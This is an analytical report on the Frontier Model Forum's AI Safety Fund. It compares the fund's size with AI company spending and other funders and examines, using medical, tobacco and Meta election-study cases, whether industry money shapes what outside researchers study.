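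Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Of this, $8.95 billion went to computing and infrastructure and $3.15 billion to staff, according to the company's share prospectus, as reported by Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. At that rate, the fund would pay for less than six hours of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

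| Compared with | Period | Amount | Fund money for the same period | Fund as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's capital spending | October 2025 to September 2026 | $159.8 billion | $3.9 million | 0.0024% |
| Anthropic's operating expenses | January to June 2026 | $17 billion | $1.9 million | 0.011% |
| Anthropic's computing costs | January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | $1.9 million | 0.022% |
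| Anthropic's share offering | November 2026 | $81.3 billion | $12 million (whole fund) | 0.015% |

These percentages show that the companies could easily afford a bigger fund, but not how big it should be. Alphabet's servers also run Search, YouTube and a cloud business, so it would need many of them even if it built no frontier models. There is no obvious reason why research grants should rise with server purchases.

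The companies' other gifts are a fairer comparison. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million, more than three times the whole fund, to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market. OpenAI pledged $5 million towards a $15 million effort to pay mathematicians who check AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*. That is five times its only known gift to the AI Safety Fund.

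### What the companies spend on safety themselves

None of the fund's four founding companies seems to publish a total for its own safety work. The expense figures reported from Anthropic's prospectus cover computing, staff and sales but don't list safety separately. OpenAI has made a related $1 billion commitment to cyberdefence, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The commitment covers AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services, so little of it is likely to fund research.

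Total safety spending would be hard to define in any case. The training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it easier to sell, and a company could count the cost of monitoring its models as either safety spending or an ordinary running cost.

A rough calculation still gives an idea of the scale. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If 1% of them worked on safety, that would be 53 people. One per cent of Anthropic's staff costs for the first half of the year is $31.5 million, more than two and a half times the whole fund. The real share is unknown but very probably higher.

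The missing figure is therefore poor evidence that the companies spend little. A company selling shares may even prefer not to advertise such costs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

### Other money for outside researchers

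The Forum, which runs the fund, had revenue of $2 million in its 2024 fiscal year and $3 million in 2025. The fund's average of $3.9 million a year is more than either figure, but less than the $5.3 million that car and engine makers gave the Health Effects Institute in the year to June 2025.

Philanthropists can outspend the fund with a single grant. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that total also covers global health, animal welfare and other causes, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

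The British government's Alignment Project, at £27 million including company money and computing credits, is also worth about $36 million.

### The fund's share of all outside grants

There seems to be no complete count of grants for outside AI safety research, so any figure for the fund's share is an estimate. One way to set an upper limit is to add up the large sums already known:

| Source | Amount |
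|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, both rounds | $9.2 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, as announced | $10 million |
| Alignment Project | $36 million |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million |
| Total | $91.2 million |

The fund supplied 10% of the total in the table. If the known sums are right, its true share must be lower, because the table leaves out Coefficient Giving's other safety grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Sentinel Bio, government-funded university research, and many smaller donors. If the full amount is two to ten times the table's total, the fund supplied 1% to 5% of it, though that range is a guess.

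The fund's share also depends on what counts as safety research. Including Anthropic's $200 million for work on the labour market would cut the upper limit from 10% to about 3%. The share is probably much larger in a narrow field such as testing for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models, because the fund paid for at least two of that field's benchmarks.

### Gifts from AI company wealth

Much larger sums may be on the way from people and organisations that own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's listing created several possible sources, which Canelakes describes using the prospectus and press estimates:

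| Source | Estimated value | When money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, owned by Anthropic | $74 billion at the price on 23 November 2026 | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Pledge by the seven founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

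The founders have pledged 80% of their shares, but the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

The estimates also change with the share price. The first three rows were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and about $144 billion at the close on 23 November, a difference of $12 billion, or a thousand times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

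If the Public Benefit Fund paid out 1% of its value each year and 1% of that payout went to safety research, researchers would receive $7.4 million a year, almost twice the AI Safety Fund's yearly average. But no safety group can budget for this money yet. None of the early gifts that Canelakes lists is a grant for technical safety research. They go to labour-market work, political advocacy, Bay Area non-profits ($50 million) and a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits ($150 million).

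The OpenAI Foundation, as OpenAI's non-profit parent is now called, began giving on a large scale sooner. It held assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly OpenAI shares, according to *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-generated summary on the Chinese site Sina Finance. According to the same summary, the foundation made $7.6 million in grants in 2024, which fits the $5.9 million in safety grants on OpenAI's tax return for that year. In 2025 it granted about $41 million, of which $40.5 million went to 208 American community non-profits. That would leave about half a million dollars for everything else, including safety research.

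The same summary reports that the OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the first eight months of 2026, but it is not clear how much of this is for safety. One of the foundation's three main programmes, AI Resilience, supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks. The sums the foundation announced that autumn were for other subjects. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 community organisations that will share $50 million.

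OpenAI's traceable gifts to outside safety research total about $15.4 million: $1 million for the AI Safety Fund, $4.9 million in Fast Grants, $7.5 million for the Alignment Project and $2 million for research on children's safety, which the company announced in November 2026 in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Eric Schmidt may have paid for the Fast Grants, in which case OpenAI's own total is closer to $10.5 million.

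Investors' wealth has reached the field more quickly. Tallinn and the couple behind Coefficient Giving, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were all paying for safety research before Anthropic went public. Tuna and Moskovitz, whose fortune began at Facebook, had also invested in Anthropic, as Tallinn had. (They moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.)

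Stan concludes from these ties that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A fall in AI share prices could therefore shrink the budgets of the groups that investigate AI companies, even if no donor objected to their work.

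### What a small grant can buy

The average second-round grant was $473,000, which Alphabet spends in minutes but which can be most of a research group's income. It would pay for three researchers for a year at about $150,000 each. A grant of that size could decide whether a group of four or five people can carry out a project, but it would add little more than 1% to Redwood's $36 million grant.

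A project's cost is also a poor guide to its value, so nobody can judge what a funder's grants achieve from its budget alone. By Luca Righetti's estimate, the widely used Virology Capabilities Test cost only about 3% of the fund, while the laboratory trial of novices cost nearly five times as much and left its main question open.

### Is the fund a token?

The companies' conduct since the 2023 launch is a stronger reason to call the fund a token than its original size. Three years on, neither the Forum nor its members seem to have announced a further contribution. In the year to September 2026, Alphabet's quarterly capital spending more than doubled, from $24 billion to $51.4 billion. The companies also made larger gifts to other causes in that period, which shows that they had money for outside work.

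The fund is a poor measure of how much the companies care about safety, because they almost certainly spend far more on their own safety teams. But the founders presented the fund as support for independent research, which a company's own employees cannot provide, however large their budget is.

Another reply is that outside researchers lack more than money. Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than funding. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

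Independent researchers are also limited by their access to models, which no grant from the fund could buy. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside groups examine its models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which also has a second-round grant from the AI Safety Fund. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI could widen that access at little cost compared with its other spending.

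The fund's record gives some support to both sides. It still had money after the second round, so a lack of cash was not its only constraint, but it rejected about nine in ten proposals. Funding 20 more at the average grant size would have cost about $9.5 million, which is more than the fund had left but less than a quarter of what Anthropic gave Public First Action in 2026. The sum the companies have been willing to pool for outsiders can fairly be called "token", but the budgets cannot show whether the companies intended it as a token gesture.

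## Whether pooled industry money shapes what outside researchers study

A researcher who is free to publish anything she finds may still depend on a company for her question, grant or data. The table shows who made each of the four decisions in eight cases. The last case is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the studies and carried them out with outside academics.

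| Case | Questions | Recipients | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund under Meridian | The founders set the focus and Meridian wrote the calls | Meridian, by invitation and then by competition | No special access offered | Open release expected, but contract terms unknown |
| AI Safety Fund under the Forum | The Forum | The Forum | None announced | No rules published |
| Laboratory trial of novices | The researchers, with advice from funders and company staff | The Forum and its partners, apparently without a competition | Models without safety classifiers | A board on which two funders had seats |
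| OpenAI's Fast Grants | OpenAI | OpenAI | No special access announced | Grantees expected to publish |
| Alignment Project | The UK's AI Security Institute | Institute staff, an outside panel and a selection board | Computing credits, but no promise of unreleased models | Researchers, though some funders may add terms |
| Health Effects Institute | Its Research Committee, after consulting sponsors | Outside reviewers, the committee and the board | The institute can see all the data | The institute publishes every report with a critique |
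| Tobacco research council | The companies and their advisers | A scientific board, or lawyers for special projects | Companies hid what they knew | Grantees published widely |
| Meta's election studies | Academics, within limits set by Meta | Two lead academics chose the team | Meta kept the raw data | Academics had the final say |

Sponsors interfered least with publication. Even the tobacco council's grantees published a great deal, and there is no public record of a company blocking a paper in any of the AI cases. Technology companies have controlled access much more tightly than publication.

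The cases differ most in who sets the research questions and who picks the grant recipients. Those two decisions are enough to change what a field studies, even if every researcher in it is honest.

### How a funder can shift a field without corrupting anyone

Scientists with company grants often say that the money did not change their views. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that this can be true of all of them and the field can still become biased, because a company can look for people whose methods already suit it and help them do more work.

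Their main example is a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors blamed irregular heartbeats for most heart attacks, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether those patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged the drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, a test that took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

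Drug companies paid for the faster kind of study. Morganroth didn't change his methods when he began working with them, but researchers with company money could publish more, and they went on to write textbooks and advise regulators. When Winkle found a possible deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, companies cancelled his contracts. A large randomised trial showed in 1989 that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial, which is good evidence that they had been honest.

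To answer the objection that the money must have influenced these people without their noticing, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which it can't. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments. Treatment A (giving no drug, in the heart example) works 50% of the time, and treatment B, the company's drug, works 45% of the time. In each round the researchers test whichever treatment they think is better, share the results with colleagues and revise their beliefs by the standard rule of probability. But they measure success in different ways, so their results vary around the true rates.

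The company pays for extra tests by any researcher whose method overstates how good B is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. Occasionally a newcomer replaces a researcher and copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying a particular person equals that person's share of all the tests.

This can matter even if the differences in method are not large. Suppose the researchers' measured rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points. About 24% of the researchers would then start with a method that makes B look better than A, and about 27% would exceed the three-point margin and receive company money.

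In the simulations, company funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger grants strengthened this effect. The funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then could not select researchers by their method.

Holman and Bruner also tested a remedy in which a public funder supports the most productive researchers. This made matters worse, because the company's grants had raised the output of the researchers it favoured, who then qualified for public grants too. Public money helped only when the funder ignored company-financed work when judging productivity.

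The AI Safety Fund's rules could have had a similar effect. Meridian Prime told applicants that it would consider their previous publications and projects, and two groups from the invited first round won grants again in the second. A grant from the fund would also strengthen a recipient's next application to a charity or a government.

### An invented example with 100 researchers

Funders can select for topics as well as methods. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, each writes one paper a year. Thirty study whether chatbots help people make weapons, and 70 study how chatbots affect their users. A funder gives grants to all 30 in the weapons group, and each now writes two papers a year. The group's share of the year's papers rises from 30% to 46% (60 of 130), although nobody has changed subject.

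Eventually all 100 researchers retire, and universities fill the posts in proportion to the number of papers on each topic. Now 46 researchers study weapons and, with grants, write 92 papers. The other 54 write one each, so the share of papers on weapons rises to 63%. If the grants continue, it reaches 77% in the next round and 87% in the one after that.

The number of papers about users stays at 70 after the grants and drops to 54 only when universities refill a fixed number of posts. In a growing field such as AI safety, a funder may add people to one topic without taking any from another.

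Temporary grants could still have a lasting effect. If the funder stops after the posts are refilled once, the weapons group's share stays at 46% instead of returning to 30%, because the new staff keep their topics.

The size of the budget matters a great deal. If the funder can afford grants for only three of the 30, the weapons group writes 33 of 103 papers (32%) in the first year, and few people would notice the change.

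Real universities replace staff gradually and judge them on more than the number of papers they publish. Most grants do not double a group's output, and other funders may notice a neglected topic and support it. The example shows how selection could work, but estimating its strength requires evidence.

### Sponsorship in medicine and other fields

Studies of drugs and medical devices provide the best evidence on how sponsors affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence moderate-quality for the first figure and low-quality for the second.

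The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for poor methods, and they did better on blinding. One likely explanation is that companies choose favourable questions. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs or with a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be faultless and still not show that a competitor's drug is better. An agenda effect can therefore make the combined results of all the trials look biased.

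The main review of how sponsors affect research topics is by Alice Fabbri and colleagues. It covers tobacco, drug, food, mining, chemical and alcohol companies, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Fabbri and colleagues found 36 articles of three kinds:

- Nineteen compared the topics of sponsored and other research. They showed that companies tend to favour work on things they can sell.
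- Seven used internal company documents. They described how companies had reshaped whole fields to support their positions in law and policy.
- Ten reported surveys of researchers or interviews with them. Most researchers knew that sponsors could influence their priorities.

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects sponsored by food companies. About 40% of the projects concerned lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, and 10% concerned highly processed food. This focus suits companies that would prefer people to blame obesity on inactivity rather than on snacks.

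These studies are strong evidence that sponsors sometimes affect what researchers study, but weaker evidence about any particular fund. Comparing topics cannot show whether the money changed anyone's plans. Company documents can show this, but outsiders mostly get them from industries in serious legal trouble, such as tobacco, and those industries may be the worst cases.

*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several researchers who found that company money had no significant effect on academic work, but it criticises both their methods and those of researchers who did find an effect. People may not notice what has influenced their choice of topic, so interviews can miss an effect. Studies of direct grants can also miss one, because a company's priorities may spread to researchers it has never paid.

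### Company ties and topics in technology research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20% of the articles mentioned a tie anywhere in the text.

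They then sorted the articles into five topics. The share of articles with company ties was similar for mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. It was higher for research on how people share misinformation and lower for research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. A company might well prefer research on sharing misinformation, because it directs attention to users' choices and away from the product's design.

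Industry ties were about average in mental health research, even though harm to users' mental health is among the most damaging accusations a social media company faces. This counts against a simple theory that companies steer academics away from anything embarrassing. A company might still influence which mental health questions researchers ask, but the study did not test for differences within topics.

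Company support was also very concentrated, with the top 10% of authors accounting for 79% of all years of company funding and collaboration, as Holman and Bruner's account would predict. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether companies had changed researchers' interests or had chosen researchers whose interests already suited them. Academic customs might also explain part of the pattern, since psychologists who run experiments on misinformation may apply for company grants more often than the mathematicians and physicists who model networks.

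*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers AI research more broadly, using the funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers met the study's standard for high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

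Highly cited researchers are more likely to get good posts and train students, so this advantage could strengthen selection. But the advantage may exist because companies are good at spotting strong researchers. The study also divides AI into only five broad subfields, such as computer vision, so it can't show whether researchers move from one safety question to another.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies, including the fund's four founders, and six American universities. The companies focused increasingly on testing models and on alignment, and less on bias. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses.

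The figure for the universities was 6%, so academics neglected these subjects almost as much as the companies did. Company grants do not explain all of that neglect. Another likely cause is a shortage of data, for which the companies are partly responsible. Researchers studying how a chatbot affects its users ideally need records of real conversations, which the companies hold. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), also led by Bak-Coleman, adds that technology companies employ large research teams with no obligation to publish what they find.

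### Meta's 2020 election studies

The outside academics who worked with Meta on its 2020 US election studies had strong written protections and took no company money, but they depended on Meta for data. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose 15 other researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The academics proposed the questions and study designs. Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The AI Safety Fund has published no comparable guarantees.

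The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not want other projects to copy it.

One of his reasons was that the academics never had the raw data on their own computers, though they could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen. Another was that Meta let them test simple changes, such as paying people to leave Facebook for a while or showing posts in chronological order, but not invent new features that might reduce polarisation.

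Meta's researchers also suggested publishing the experiments first, and they expected those papers to show the smallest effects. Wagner also saw an innocent reason for this order, because experiments were the quickest to analyse and the easiest to place in a leading journal. Meta refused one team data on who followed whom, but after a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that such data could have been available. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

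The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* as further research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought Clegg's statement went further than the papers did, and noted that no serious researcher had blamed social media alone.

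Critics later found a more basic problem with one of the experiments, which compared Facebook's usual feed with posts in order of time. During the experiment, around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the usual feed to push down untrustworthy election news. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that these changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to Courthouse News. The experiment may therefore have made Facebook's usual feed look better at limiting misinformation than it normally was.

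This does not show that Meta rigged the study, and the changes were probably good for users. But the academics were measuring a product that Meta could alter at any time. AI companies have the same power over any model they run on their own servers.

A later paper from the project gives some support to the innocent explanation for the publication order. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or political knowledge, so small effects were not limited to the papers that came out first.

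### What the fund's calls left out

The AI Safety Fund's three calls listed 15 topics, most of them about misuse or about testing and controlling models. None concerned the companies' own conduct, such as whether they follow their safety policies or how they decide that a model is ready for release. The calls did not offer applicants a way to study unreleased models, and no topic covered effects on jobs, mental health or politics. Meridian Prime came closest to social effects when it requested tests of whether watermarks and similar labels for AI-made content are fair and protect privacy. Judging by their titles, none of the second-round projects do this.

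Applicants could suggest other topics, but only within the subject of each call. A study of whether developers keep their promises about biological testing might have fitted the biosecurity call, although it would have scored poorly on the technical criteria. A study of chatbots and loneliness would not have fitted any of the calls.

The fund originally restricted its grants to work on deployed models, but this did not lead to research on everyday use. Strauss and colleagues would class most of the resulting benchmarks as pre-deployment research, because they test a model under controlled conditions rather than in use by ordinary users.

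The match with the industry's priorities was deliberate. While Meridian still ran the fund, the Frontier Model Forum described the fund's mission as "aligned with the mandate" of the Forum. The fund's founders helped set its agenda, but that agenda shaped outside research only if it led researchers to study something they otherwise would not have.

### Other explanations for the fund's priorities

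**Many other funders want the same research.** Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has asked for research on how to bypass models' safeguards and how to strengthen them. The Foresight Institute offers $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year through its *Request for Proposals* on security technologies for AI, more than the AI Safety Fund's yearly average. The British government's Alignment Project also concentrates on severe risks. Researchers who wanted to study these subjects could apply elsewhere, so the fund probably changed fewer careers than its calls for proposals alone would suggest.

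But some of these funders are not independent of the companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* supports research on large numbers of interacting AI agents, much like the AI Safety Fund's grant to the University of Toronto. The foundation's partners in the fund include Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences, as well as a British government research agency. Because Google and Schmidt Sciences back both funds, the fact that both support research on agents is poor evidence that the subject would have attracted as much money without the industry.

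The ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* names the AI Safety Fund and argues that researchers still need a funder outside the industry, because companies have reason to prefer safety work that improves their finances. The ARM Fund has an interest in this argument, since it wants donations to provide such funding. The argument also only partly fits the AI Safety Fund's biosecurity grants, since a worrying benchmark score can cost a company money.

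At least one of the fund's donors, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, supports a broader agenda. It also helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues that criticises company research as narrow. The foundation may see the two grants as complementary, and a gap in what one fund supports does less harm when its donors fill it elsewhere.

SecureBio studied biological risks and Apollo Research studied deceptive AI before they won second-round grants, which is good evidence that the fund did not draw them away from other subjects. The fund may still have shaped research through selection, by giving more resources to groups already doing the work it favoured. The size of that effect depends on how much extra work the money produced. In SecureBio's case the increase may have been modest, because its tests of AI agents were already under way.

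The fund supplied perhaps 1% to 5% of the money for outside AI safety research, so it could hardly have redirected the whole field. Its effect could be much larger in a small specialty such as biological benchmarks. Developers already use the Virology Capabilities Test widely, and other researchers may adopt it because others report scores on it. A cheap benchmark can influence methods in this way long after its grant has run out.

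A call for proposals can also affect unsuccessful applicants, which a count of the fund's grants would miss. Some of those in the second round may have dropped their ideas, while others may have found funding elsewhere or stayed interested in a subject they first explored for the application.

The fund probably led to more work on biological testing and had little effect on AI safety research as a whole. The evidence for the increase comes from a handful of projects, and nobody has measured the fund's effect on the wider field.

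### What data would settle the question

The most useful comparison would be between teams that narrowly won a grant and teams that narrowly lost. Both groups wanted to do similar work and wrote proposals of similar quality, so later differences would come mostly from the money. An investigator could sort each team's papers by topic for the three years on either side of the competition, then see whether the winners had moved further towards the fund's subjects.

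The second round had enough applicants for such a study, but only 11 winners. If the investigator compared ten narrow winners with ten narrow losers, and the change in their topics typically varied by 25 percentage points from team to team, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 31 points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Some losers may also have carried out the same projects with other money, which would make the fund's effect look smaller than it was.

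The Alignment Project could provide a larger sample, because it funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted teams and rejected 41. If teams varied by the same amount, an investigator could detect an effect of about 14 points. Some of those decisions were probably not close, so the rejected proposals may have been weaker. The comparison would also measure the effect of receiving a grant, but would not separate the effect of company money from that of government money.

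Neither comparison would include people who never applied because the calls didn't fit their research. To learn about them, an investigator could ask a broad sample of researchers to record their plans before a new call came out, then check a year or two later who had changed their plans.

The Forum could start by publishing information it probably already has. It could name the other ten first-round recipients, whose work outsiders cannot otherwise trace to the fund. Published papers are a poor substitute for such a list. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, public funding records had captured only 14% of the years in which companies had supported those editors. The Forum could also publish the subjects of the rejected proposals, without the applicants' names. If many good proposals outside the favoured topics were rejected, the reviewers' choices narrowed the agenda,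 but if hardly any such proposals arrived, the calls may have put people off.

If the companies put more money into the fund, the Forum could also draw lots among proposals that reviewers rated equally. An investigator could then compare the funded and unfunded teams, as in a randomized drug trial.
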